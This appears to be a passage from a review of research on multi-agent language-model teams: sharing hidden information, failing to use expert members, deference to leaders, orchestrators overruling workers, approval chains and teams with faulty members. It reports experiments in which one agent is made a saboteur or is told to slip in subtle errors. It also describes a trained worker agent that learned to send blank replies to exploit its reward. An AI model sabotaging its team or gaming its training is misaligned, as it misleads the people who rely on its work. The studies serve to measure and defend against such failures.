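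*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a collection of 65 such tasks for agents. In one task, four agents choose where people should take shelter. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has volunteers and shelter. North Hill has only a school with little privacy, and a mudslide blocks the walking trails to it.

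Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fire has blocked that truck. Together, these facts suggest that neither the bridge nor the tunnel is safe, which leaves the road to North Hill. Any one fact is easy to overlook, and the agents don't know that they have different information.

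Across 15 models, teams chose correctly after discussion 30.1% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. The best team, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. Larger teams seemed to benefit less from discussion. With GPT-4.1, it raised accuracy by 35 points in teams of three but by less than one point in teams of seven, though the tasks differed by team size.

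Li and colleagues then tested whether the agents failed to share the facts or failed to use them. On 18 tasks, they made every agent disclose everything it knew in the first round. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% with GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which shows that the agents could use the facts once they had them. The usual gain may be smaller, because the starting scores on these tasks were unusually low. GPT-4.1 had scored 32.1% on a larger set of tasks for four agents. Merely asking agents to share everything worked less well, with GPT-4.1 reaching 47% on three tasks.

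A short procedure that gave no agent authority over another also helped. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the best evidence and voted. Accuracy on the 18 tasks rose to between 73% and 80% with the three models tested.

He and colleagues tested a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, on HiddenBench and compared different kinds of messages. Four agents reached 68.8% accuracy after an ordinary two-round debate. When they could only forward their private facts to each other, they reached 95.9%, slightly more than the 94.2% of a fully informed single agent with the same budget. When every agent received all the facts together with the others' comments, accuracy was 88.1%, because the comments sometimes misled even an agent that had every fact. An argument based on part of the evidence can be persuasive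 and wrong, so agents may do better to exchange facts before conclusions.

### Teams that fall short of their best member

Members of a team can also differ in ability. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams of equals recognise their most capable member and follow its lead. Four agents, none with a role or any authority, answered privately, stated their answers in random order and held four rounds of open discussion. Each then gave a final answer, and the majority answer became the team's.

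In the first set of tests, the teams ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini or a mixture of the two. In two of the tasks, both survival exercises, the team ranked 15 items by usefulness after a crash on the Moon or a yacht fire at sea. In the third, a hidden-profile task, the team ranked four candidates for student president. The researchers made one agent an expert by giving it the specialists' reasoning or, in the election task, all the hidden information. They measured error by adding up how many places each item was from its correct position.

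| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

The team of four experts did about as well as an expert alone, so discussion alone did not add errors. The errors appeared when three of the four members knew less than the fourth. On the survival tasks, telling the team who the expert was hardly helped, even though the team had instructions to start from the expert's ranking and avoid compromises. Human groups in earlier research matched their expert once they knew who it was.

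Naming experts worked better in a version of the election where each agent knew the hidden facts about a different candidate. When the team learned who knew what, its error fell from 5.0 to 3.8. A single agent with all the information had an error of 2.6.

The second set of tests gave teams of four different models, including some of the strongest of 2025, 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The benchmarks cover general knowledge and reasoning (MMLU Pro), graduate science (GPQA Diamond), short factual questions (SimpleQA), very hard questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam) and mathematics (MATH-500). The table gives accuracy in percent.

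| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Team discussion | Best single model | Discussion with expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 83 | 86 | 86.5 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73 | 76 | 78 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 44 | 51 | 52 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14 | 28 | 29 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 61 | 63 | 73.5 | 75 | 79.0 |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member, meaning whichever model got a particular question right. This is a demanding standard, because a weak model that guesses correctly counts as the best member for that question. On Humanity's Last Exam, at least one member was right on 47.5% of the questions and the team was right on 28%, a relative shortfall of 41.1%. Compared with the best single model, the teams were only 0.5 to 2 points behind on four benchmarks and 10.5 points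 behind on MATH-500.

Discussion also beat a vote on all five benchmarks, by 2 to 14 points. This differs from the result in *Debate or Vote*, probably because the team members here were not copies of one model. When one model is much stronger than the others, they often outvote it, but in a discussion it has a chance to persuade them. However, discussion used far more computation, which gave it an advantage in this comparison.

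### Finding the expert and using the expert

Pappu and colleagues divide a team's shortfall into two parts. The identification gap is how much the team improves when told who the expert is. The leveraging gap is the shortfall that remains. They conclude that leveraging is the main problem, and the survival exercises support this conclusion. On the Moon task, naming the expert did not improve the team's performance.

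The benchmark results are less clear. Naming the expert closed about 80% of the gap on SimpleQA, 75% on MATH-500, 55% on GPQA Diamond and 41% on Humanity's Last Exam, but none of it on MMLU Pro. Finding the expert was therefore the larger problem on three of the five benchmarks. Pappu and colleagues write in their summary that teams lose up to 41.1% even when they know the expert, but that figure comes from teams that did not know. The remaining gap for teams that did know was between 4% and 24%.

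Identifying the expert would be difficult in practice. The researchers used the correct answers to pick the expert for each question, which a working team couldn't do. They also used software to find the most effective wording for naming the expert, and one resulting prompt described the expert's answer as "known to be correct".

### Averaging, team size and sabotage

To find out why teams made poor use of a known expert, Pappu and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, label what agents did in 30 conversations for each of the three ranking tasks. In one conversation about the Moon task, the expert explained why a portable heater should stay low on the list. Another agent accepted that the expert had "valid points" but proposed a compromise that put the heater in about eighth place.

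Such compromises correlated with worse results on the Moon task (0.55 with the team's shortfall) and in the election (0.69). Teams also did worse when the expert gave way, and better when the others deferred to it. The patterns for the yacht fire were similar but not statistically significant. These correlations don't prove that compromise caused the errors, since an expert that argued badly could have led to both the compromise and the errors. Rankings also make compromise unusually easy, because agents can place a heater halfway between two proposed positions, which they can't do with two options in a multiple-choice question.

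Simple averaging shows why a larger team would make this worse. Suppose the expert correctly puts an item in 13th place and everyone else puts it fourth. The average position is 8.5 in a team of two, 6.3 in a team of four and 5.1 in a team of eight. In the experiment, the gap between team and expert grew from two agents to four and eight on all three tasks. Even the largest teams had only one expert, so this result shows the effect of adding less informed members. Adding experts might have had the opposite effect.

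The same averaging limits the damage from a saboteur. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team's result worse. No other agent had special information. On both survival tasks, these teams did only slightly worse than teams without a saboteur. If the saboteur ranks an item 15th and three others rank it fourth, the average is 6.8. A team that simply trusted outliers more would use its expert better but lose this protection, because averaging treats a lone expert and a lone saboteur the same way. The test had only three runs per condition, and a saboteur that made plausible changes might have done more harm than one with an obviously terrible ranking.

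### Would a leader use the expert better?

Pappu and colleagues found a weakness in teams of equals, but they did not test a team with a leader. A leader would help if it were the expert, or if it could identify the expert and follow its advice. Otherwise, it could misjudge the expert as the group does, and the other agents could not outvote it.

We can roughly estimate from their figures what a good leader could add. If the strongest model had the final say and ignored everyone else, the team would score the same as that model alone, which is 0.5 to 2 points better than the discussion on four benchmarks and 10.5 points better on MATH-500. To do much better, the leader would have to recognise when a generally weaker model was right. Even with the final say, an expert might still give up its view, because the experts in these conversations sometimes gave way to the group.

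A weighted vote is another way to give the expert more influence. If members make mistakes independently, the best weight for a member that is right with probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), a formula that *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives for questions with two possible answers. A member that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.4. In a team with one 90% member and three 60% members, the expert outweighs the other three together and so decides every answer. The team is then right 90% of the time, compared with 76% under an equal vote with ties broken at random.

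Weighting agents requires some basis for the weights, such as a record of past questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that weighting seven models by measured reliability beat an equal vote. On MMLU-Pro, the equal vote scored 84.2%, below the best single model at 88.0%. The models did not discuss the questions, so the result doesn't show whether weights would make up for the compromises that agents reach in conversation.

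Experiments that add a central agent to a discussion have had very different results. In the centralized debates in *Debate or Vote*, one agent read the others' answers and wrote the updated answer in every round. This was the worst method on average with both models, Qwen and Llama. With Qwen, nearly all the loss compared with open debate came from mathematics, while Llama also did worse on most of the other benchmarks. The central agent ran on the same small model as the other agents, so it had no special ability to pick the best answer.

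He and colleagues found that a reviewer choosing among the members' answers beat a vote on all four benchmarks where they tried it. But the reviewer had 27 billion parameters and the members had 9 billion, so it may have succeeded because it was a better judge than they were. A reviewer the same size as the members might not have beaten the vote.

On hidden-profile tasks, a central agent can help by collecting information. Li and colleagues added a "secretary" that after each round summarised everything the agents had disclosed, though it couldn't include facts that no agent had mentioned. Accuracy rose from 17% to 71% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 4% to 24% with GPT-4.1.

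He and colleagues limited each agent to reading one message but let agents transfer this allowance to teammates. Teams without transfers scored 49.6%. With transfers allowed, about a third of the teams created a hub, an agent that could read everything, and average accuracy rose to 67.7%. When the researchers gave one agent the team's whole allowance from the start, accuracy reached 86.3%. The hub sent its analysis to the others, but the team still decided by counting answers. The hub's advantage depended on the reading limit, because agents that could freely forward facts had reached 95.9% without a hub.

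None of these experiments placed a leader over the kind of mixed team that Pappu and colleagues studied, so we don't know whether a leader would help such a team make better use of an expert. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* describes a model from organisation theory in which teams of equals drift towards vague, averaged positions, while teams with a leader reach a clear position but may stop looking for alternatives too soon. The model assumes that a leader really changes members' minds, but language-model agents may only comply. The leader would then see agreement without knowing whether anyone had been persuaded.

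## Do agents under a leader still think for themselves?

An agent may agree with its leader because the leader's reasons convinced it, or only because models tend to go along with what they read, and its reply looks the same in both cases. Experiments have found correct answers disappearing at each stage of the exchange between leader and worker. They have also found that a unanimous group of equals can sway an agent far more than a leader's title does, though only a few experiments compare the two directly.

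### Three ways to lose a right answer

Suppose a user asks how many ways there are to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The word has seven letters, with two Es and two Ls, so the answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260. The leader overlooks the second E and gets 7!/2! = 2,520, but the worker would get the right answer on its own.

When a leader frames a problem, its brief determines how the worker sees it. For example, a leader counting the arrangements of a word's letters might ask the worker only to calculate 7!/2!. The worker correctly replies 2,520, but it never sees the word, so it can't notice that the leader missed the second E.

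A worker defers when it adopts the leader's view. For example, the leader passes on the user's question but adds that the answer seems to be 2,520. The worker counts two Es and gets 1,260, then drops its own result and confirms the leader's.

In filtering, the leader drops or overrules what the worker reports. For example, the worker replies 1,260 and points out the second E, but the leader uses its own count and tells the user 2,520.

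All three failures give the user the same wrong answer, but they need different remedies. Sending the worker the user's original question helps against framing, and collecting the worker's answer before it sees the leader's helps against deference. Neither helps against filtering, because in that case the leader has the right answer and doesn't use it.

### Briefs that change the question

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of framing. An orchestrator had to find the release year of *The Calamity Club*, a book newer than its training data. It assumed the title was a film's and asked a worker for the film's release year. The worker received only this brief, so it had no reason to look for a book.

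The experiment used lists of simple facts, such as the publication years of five books or the economic growth of four countries. Either a single agent searched the web for every item, or an orchestrator without web access gave each item to a worker running on the same model. On facts from before the models' training data ended, both arrangements averaged 77% accuracy. On newer facts, the single agent scored 75% and the orchestrated team 66%. The largest gap was with GPT-5 on recent growth rates, where the single agent scored 89% and the team 35%. The team could run up to twice as many searches as the single agent, so a shortage of searches can't explain its lower accuracy.

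Framing would produce this pattern, because an orchestrator that lacks a fact is more likely to put a wrong guess into the brief. But the averages also include other problems. In one case, the orchestrator told a worker to use the World Bank's website, which blocked automated access. The worker didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Results improved only a little when Stojanovska and colleagues told workers to report failed searches.

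### Titles and numbers

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured deference in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions alone, then read the answers of six simulated colleagues, given without reasons, and answered again. In half of the conditions, one colleague had a title such as "team leader" or "research director". The table shows how often the models changed their answers, in percent.

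| Colleagues' answers | Change | No title | One colleague with a title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three right, three different wrong ones | Right to wrong | 15.6 | 20.6 |
| All the same wrong answer | Right to wrong | 62.9 | 65.0 |
| Three right, three different wrong ones | Wrong to right | 32.7 | 30.4 |
| All right | Wrong to right | 51.5 | 54.0 |

When the colleagues disagreed, giving one of them a title made models abandon 5 percentage points more of their right answers. When the colleagues all agreed on a wrong answer, the loss rose by 47 points without any title. If the title sometimes went to a colleague with the right answer, the effect of a wrong leader would be larger than 5 points, but probably still far below 47.

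Models varied widely around the averages. When six other agents were wrong, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its right answers and Gemma-2-9B only 18.4%. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) takes its human baseline from Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, in which people conformed on about 32% of trials when everyone else gave the same wrong answer. Asch's participants only had to compare the lengths of lines, so the tasks are not equivalent.

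Qu et al. also raised the number of colleagues with titles from one to five. Models then switched to the titled colleagues' answer about 30 points more often, whether it was right or wrong. But the colleagues without titles all gave the opposite answer, so the number of colleagues supporting the titled answer also rose from one to five. Much of the increase may therefore come from the number of supporters rather than their rank. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) found that conformity grew with the size of the majority even without a leader.

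Two other experiments found no simple effect of rank. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), eight models followed a stated norm 80% to 88% of the time, whether it came from a few people's casual remarks or from an executive's order. The experiment tested norms, so it doesn't show how often a leader talks an agent out of a correct fact. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) gave agents the roles of teacher and student in a card-selection task. The roles made the discussion more rigid, though the teachers did not simply dominate it.

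A title may affect the agent that holds it more than it affects other agents. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had two agents discuss which of two texts was better. In one experiment, they took conversations between two agents labelled "General Public" and changed only the second agent's label. They asked both agents for their verdicts at several points in each conversation.

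With DeepSeek R1 and 80 pairs of texts, the two agents' opening verdicts differed in 5 cases when both had the ordinary label and in 15 when the second agent was labelled "Leader". By the fourth turn, the first agent had adopted the second agent's verdict in 4 of the 5 cases with an ordinary partner and in all 15 with a leader. So the first agent usually gave way to either partner, while the label made the second agent keep its own view.

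With GPT-4o, by contrast, disagreements with a leader fell only from 24 to 20, while disagreements with an ordinary partner fell from 7 to 1. Choi, Kwon and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's tendency to rate both texts equally when it has an authoritative role, which gives the other agent no position to follow. Because their task had no right answers, the results show which agents changed their position but not whether they were wrong to do so.

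Prompts that encourage more thought help only partly. When the other agents all agreed on a wrong answer, models gave up 64% of their correct answers. Qu and colleagues reduced this to 37% by asking the models to reason step by step, but the models also became less likely to accept a correct answer from others. Asking them to reconsider at the end had similar effects.

### What leaders do with the reports

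In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested filtering with eight current models in roles taken from real institutions. In the first test, one agent acted as the area chair of a scientific conference, who reads a paper and its reviews and recommends whether to accept it. Three vague reviews argued against the conference's actual decision, while one detailed review argued for it. A second agent, the program chair, read the recommendation, the paper and the reviews, and made the final decision.

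The final decision followed the three vague reviews 48% of the time, ranging from 20% with Claude Opus 5 to 71% with GLM-5.3. Part of this reflects the models' own disagreement with the conference, which also occurs when they read only the paper. Compared with decisions from the paper alone, the vague reviews raised this rate by 17 percentage points on average, ranging from no increase with Claude Opus 5 to 47 points with GLM-5.3. Removing the reviewers' numerical scores made little difference, so the models were responding to the positions in the reviews' text.

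Explicit instructions about the chairs' duties, including one to override recommendations that merely counted votes, reduced the overall rate to 28%. They also reduced how often the chairs followed a majority with detailed reviews, from 99% to 91%.

The program chair, the second layer of authority, rarely corrected the area chair. Without the extra instructions, the two agreed in 933 of 944 cases. Both read the same material, so some of this agreement would have occurred without deference.

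Leaders also leave out caveats. In another test by Xie and colleagues, an agent wrote a parliamentary committee's report from witnesses' evidence. Each key claim came with two limitations, such as a small sample or a restricted period. Depending on the model, the report left out both limitations for 20% to 65% of the claims it included. By contrast, agents acting as judges repeated a planted falsehood in only 2.9% of rulings when they could check it against the case record.

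A leader can also reject a worker's finding outright. In one run of *Lost in Delegation*, a worker correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The orchestrator believed the year was 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong."

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports how often such decisions were right when a single model judged several agents' solutions to mathematics problems. When most agents were right, the judge was wrong on 10.4% of school problems and 16.7% of competition problems, all of which a majority vote would have got right. When only a minority was right, a vote would have got every problem wrong, but the judge was right on 6.7% of school problems and 72.7% of competition problems.

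Whether such a judge does better than a majority vote depends on how often the minority is correct and how often the majority is. On the competition problems, the judge does better if there is at least one case with a correct minority for every four or five with a correct majority. On the school problems, it would need about three cases with a correct minority for every two with a correct majority, which is unlikely if the agents are competent. Another method, which compared solutions at the points where they diverged, chose the correct answer in at least 91% of cases with a correct majority and in 65% and 82% of cases with a correct minority. A leader therefore does better by checking the disputed step than by picking the solution that looks best overall.

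Some teams have a leader but still keep or drop findings according to how many agents support them. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes a case in which a radiology agent correctly identified enlarged ventricles on a brain scan. Agents for cardiology and internal medicine called the ventricles normal, and the team's final answer followed them. The radiology agent's finding remained in the record, but no agent checked the image again.

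Leaders do need some independence from their workers. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) had a central agent and six workers judge whether news claims were true, and varied the weight given to the central agent's own view. If all the agents are equally confident, the weights correspond to votes. With GPT-4o, accuracy was 69% when only the workers counted, 77% when the central agent had one vote, 82% when it had three, and 77% when only its own view counted. With three votes, the central agent needed at least two workers on its side to prevail.

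A GPT-4o leader agreed with 88% of the verdicts from its GPT-4o workers and 76% of those from its Llama workers, although the two groups were almost equally accurate. Han and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards familiar reasoning. However, copies of one model tend to reach the same verdicts without influencing each other, so the difference in agreement may not reflect a bias in how the leader read the reports.

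Training can make a leader a better judge of its workers. *How to Train a Leader* (2025) found that leaders' accuracy fell sharply when few of their workers were right, but fell much less for a leader trained on its workers' answers.

### How training can make a worker passive

The ELLIPSE question comes from *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which studied how one agent in a pair becomes "lazy". A planning agent sets out the approach, a reasoning agent carries out the steps, and they take turns until the planner ends the conversation. Both run on the same model with different prompts. In the original exchange, the planner made the mistake with the letter E and calculated 2,520 itself. The reasoning agent sent back a blank reply, then repeated 2,520 after the planner declared the work finished.

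The pair had learned this behaviour through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The model tries each problem many times, and the training reinforces the attempts that score better than the others. The training scores only the final answer and applies that score to every turn of the conversation. It divides each turn's effect on the model by the number of turns to avoid favouring long conversations.

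That division favours short conversations instead. A turn's effect on training is Z/T, where Z is the size of its training signal and T is the number of turns in the conversation. Suppose two conversations begin the same way and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in six. If Z is the same, the turn where they diverge has three times as much effect in the short conversation. Early in training, conversations with blank or copied replies were shorter than the others, so the training rewarded those replies more strongly when the answer was right.

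Zhang and colleagues say the same bias gives short failed conversations a smaller penalty. Their formula implies a larger one, because it divides by a smaller number when the conversation is short. Their explanation therefore works only for successful conversations.

To measure one agent's influence on the other, the researchers hid a single turn from the model and recorded how much its predictions for the next turn changed. During training they used a version that needed less computation, which compares how probable the actual next turn is with and without the earlier one. They averaged this over turns with nearly the same meaning to reduce the effect of wording. Under the original training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero while the planner's grew.

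Telling the reasoning agent never to send blank replies and telling the planner to leave the calculation to it reduced the imbalance but didn't remove it. The full remedy removes the division by the number of turns, rewards turns that influence what follows, and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. The agent is rewarded for restarting when this makes a right answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. With these changes, both agents' influence rose during training. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

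| Size of model | Trained single agent | Untrained pair | Pair with original training | Pair with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 45.7 | 30.6 | 42.6 | 48.1 |
| 7 billion | 55.1 | 50.2 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion | 58.1 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

With the original training, the pair did worse than a single agent at every model size, and with the remedy it did better. Zhang and colleagues then removed each part of the remedy in turn, testing the 7-billion-parameter model on four of the benchmarks. The full version averaged 50.0%, compared with 46.2% for the single agent. The pair scored 43.6% without the influence reward, 45.0% without the change to the division, and 47.2% without restarts. Active participation therefore brought the pair about level with the single agent, and most of its lead came from being able to abandon a bad start.

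The training method caused this more than the planner's authority did. The reasoning agent could send a blank reply without penalty because the planner spoke first and could do the whole job. Models that developers team up without training them together would not pick up this habit. Influence is also different from independent thought, since a misleading reply influences the planner too.

### Is the loss greater than among peers?

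Agents without a leader also abandon right answers. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared groups' initial majorities with their final answers. Of the majorities that started out right, about 9% ended up wrong in groups of three and 11% in groups of seven. Correct minorities did worse in larger groups. They lost in 11.4% of all cases with three agents and 17.7% with seven, while the share in which they prevailed fell from 7.9% to 2.5%. These losses are in the same range as the judge's 10.4% and 16.7% on mathematics problems, but the tasks and models differ too much to rank leaderless groups against the judge.

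A fair comparison would give every team the same agents and first answers, then put some teams under a leader and let the others talk as equals. Kwak (2026), in *Leadership as Coordination Control*, came closest to this. Teams of three agents answered questions about common sense, likely explanations and social norms, and every arrangement started from the same stored answers. In the flat team, the agents discussed these answers. In the others, fixed rules determined when the agents revised, explored or stopped. Kwak based three of these rules on theories of human leadership. For comparison, Kwak added a generic rule under which every agent revises until the team agrees.

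| After the first answers | Wrong majorities repaired | Right majorities lost |
|---|---|---|
| Open discussion | 7.5% | 2.1% |
| Everyone revises until the team agrees | 9.7% | 3.4% |
| Accept answers that meet a standard, revise the rest | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Shared goal, with a different direction for each agent | 10.6% | 4.1% |
| Reopen the discussion when agents disagree | 14.0% | 4.1% |

The rule that reopened discussion lost about twice as many correct majorities as open discussion did, but it also corrected about twice as many wrong ones. Across 2,853 correct majorities and 1,194 wrong ones, it produced about 50 more correct answers than a vote on the first answers, compared with about 30 more for open discussion. The strictest rule, which accepted or rejected individual answers, changed almost nothing.

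These rules don't favor any answer, so agents couldn't defer to them as they might to a leader that had already chosen one. Kwak also tried a language model that coordinated the team with messages in its own words, while a vote still decided the final answer. With Gemma, one of the three models, accuracy was 5.7 to 8.3 points lower than with a vote on the first answers, across all four sets of questions. In the main experiment, open discussion among Gemma agents changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +3.3 points. Since the coordinator couldn't overrule anyone, its messages must have led agents to give up right answers that they mostly kept when they talked as equals. Where the first majority was reliable, the other two models did about as well under the coordinator as with a vote, so the harm may be specific to Gemma.

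The full comparison is still missing. It would need a leader with its own view and the final say, private answers from every agent before and after the leader speaks, and the same agents discussing the same questions as equals. Muralidharan and colleagues gave their leader the power to overrule a majority but compared the teams by accuracy. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* changed a single link of authority and compared the quality of the reports. A leader could raise or lower either measure whether or not its workers kept forming their own views.

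## What happens when a worker, or the leader, is wrong?

The leader can catch a worker's mistake before it reaches the user, but a mistake by the leader can end up in every worker's brief. In several experiments, a wrong leader did more damage than a wrong worker. Extra checks catch some mistakes but also block some good work. They catch far fewer mistakes when the checker runs on the same model as the agent it checks.

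### One approval or two

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of organising reviewers who sometimes misjudge proposals. In a "hierarchy", a proposal goes ahead only if a lower reviewer and then a higher one approve it. In a "polyarchy", either of two reviewers can approve it alone. Their hierarchy is only a chain of approvals, in which nobody assigns work.

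If two independent reviewers each accept a proposal with probability p, both accept it with probability p², and at least one accepts it with probability 1 − (1 − p)². Suppose each reviewer accepts 80% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones. Then both reviewers accept 64% of good proposals and 9% of bad ones, while at least one accepts 96% of good proposals and 51% of bad ones.

| Rule | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted |
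|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% |
| Both of two must approve | 64% | 9% |
| Either of two may approve | 96% | 51% |
| Two of three must approve | 90% | 22% |

Each extra layer of approval blocks more bad work, but also more good work. With three layers, under 3% of bad proposals would get through, but only 51% of good ones would. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a team of this kind, in which critic agents can veto the work of planners and executors.

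The two-reviewer rules differ only in how they treat split verdicts, which occur for 32% of good proposals and 42% of bad ones. If half of all proposals are good, and accepting a bad one does as much harm as accepting a good one does good, it is better to require both approvals, so that a split verdict means rejection. If more than 57% are good, it is better to require only one. A second approval is therefore harder to justify when the workers are reliable. It makes more sense for a change to a payment system, where a mistake is expensive, than for a list of leads that someone will follow up anyway.

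*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the theory to committees that need k approvals from n members. In the example, requiring two approvals out of three reduces both kinds of error compared with a single reviewer. A chain of approvals can't reduce both, because one mistaken rejection stops a good proposal, but it needs fewer reviews. If half the proposals are good, the lower reviewer passes on 55% of all proposals, so a chain of two averages 1.55 reviews per proposal, while the committee needs three.

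The calculation also assumes that reviewers keep the same standards whatever their position in the chain. Sah and Stiglitz show that a sensible reviewer is more willing to accept doubtful proposals when another reviewer will check them. A designer who adds a layer should therefore remeasure the whole chain's error rates, because the agents below may have become less strict.

### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

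All of these percentages assume that the reviewers err independently. Li and Hai (2026) tested how far this holds for language models in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, using 174,384 votes they collected from 28 models. The models judged whether evidence supported a claim, whether a mathematical solution was correct, whether a program worked and whether an answer was true.

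In their theory, each reviewer gives a proposal a hidden score and accepts it if the score is good enough. The correlation between two reviewers' scores is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err on the same cases, given equal error rates. For repeated runs of one model, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. For open models from different families, the mean was about 0.6. The table applies the theory to the same two reviewers, listing the share of good proposals they accept, then the share of bad ones.

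| Rule | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | 64% / 9% | 70% / 17% | 80% / 30% |
| Either may approve | 96% / 51% | 90% / 43% | 80% / 30% |

If the reviewers make identical errors, a second review takes more work but catches no more bad proposals. Using two different models still provides some protection, but nearly twice as many bad proposals get past them as the simple calculation predicts.

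Adding more reviewers doesn't solve the problem. If each is right with probability a, and their scores have correlation ρ, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a)/√ρ)

as the committee grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of reviewers would accept 86% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones. Three independent reviewers would do better on both counts, with 90% and 22%.

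In the data, a majority vote among three runs of the same model hardly reduced the average loss. Those runs differed only in random sampling, so copies with different evidence or tools might share fewer errors. Using models from different families does not guarantee independent errors either. After adjusting for capability and type of task, Li and Hai found no clear link between model family and shared errors on bad proposals. Designers would have to measure shared errors on their own tasks. They can gain more by setting the number of required approvals according to the loss from each kind of error. In these tests, that produced about four fifths of the improvement over a majority vote.

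### How much a checking hub can catch

An orchestrator that reviews its workers' reports adds a second layer of approval for many agents at once. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* derives an upper bound on the failure rate of such a team. Suppose n workers have the same error rate, one uncorrected error spoils the result, and the orchestrator catches a share d of the errors. The team's failure rate is then at most n(1 − d) times the error rate of one worker.

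To keep n(1 − d) at or below 1, the hub has to catch at least 1 − 1/n of the errors, which is 67% with three workers, 90% with ten and 99% with a hundred. A hub that checks well enough for a small team may therefore miss too many errors in a large one, and the larger number of reports also makes checking harder.

The derivation assumes that workers err independently and that the hub catches the same share of every worker's errors. The limit holds even if errors aren't independent, because the chance that at least one gets through is at most the sum of the separate chances. The second assumption is harder to defend. If three workers misread an ambiguous brief in the same way, their reports agree, and a hub that looks for contradictions finds none. Shared mistakes spoil fewer results than separate ones because they occur together, but the hub is much less likely to notice them. A test suite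 or another tool can help because it won't necessarily fail in the same way as a language model.

The formula also leaves out the hub's own mistakes. If the reviewer in the three-worker example also introduces an error 10% of the time, and nobody checks its work, the failure rate rises from 14.3% to 22.8%. If the reviewer's error rate were about 15%, the team would do no better than it did without a reviewer.

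### Teams with one faulty agent

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent in each team faulty, without telling the others, and measured how far performance fell. They either gave the agent instructions that led it to make subtle mistakes or put mistakes into its messages. The teams ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and worked on 164 programming problems, 50 mathematics questions with hidden traps, 100 ambiguous sentences to translate and 80 comparisons of chatbot answers.

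The researchers tested two existing systems for each of three structures. The drops are from the 2025 version of the paper.

| Structure | How agents communicate | Systems | Drop in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A higher agent sits above agents that also talk to each other | Debate with a judge, AgentVerse | 5.5% |
| Flat | All agents exchange messages | Camel, SPP | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 23.7% |

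The order was the same with both models and both ways of introducing mistakes, but the size of the drops is less certain. In the paper's conclusion, the drops for hierarchical teams are 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, which can't average to 5.5%. The mix of tasks may also have favoured hierarchical teams, because both hierarchical systems did all four tasks while one linear and one flat system did only programming. Performance fell by 22.6% on programming but by less than 10% on each of the other tasks.

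Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical teams' resilience to a higher agent that sees several versions of the same answer. In the debate with a judge, both debaters work on the whole question, so if one is faulty, the judge can still choose the other's answer. An orchestrator whose workers each research a different part of a merger has no second version to choose. In the linear teams, the faulty agent wrote the code, and no other agent wrote a competing version. The result is better evidence for duplicating work and having an agent choose between the versions than for a chain of command.

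Teams can also resist a faulty member without a judge. The teams of equals that faced a saboteur on the survival exercises limited the damage by averaging. Huang and colleagues tried two other remedies: telling every agent that it could challenge the messages it received, and adding an inspector that corrected messages between agents. The table shows scores on the programming problems for Self-collaboration, a linear team of an analyst, a coder and a tester.

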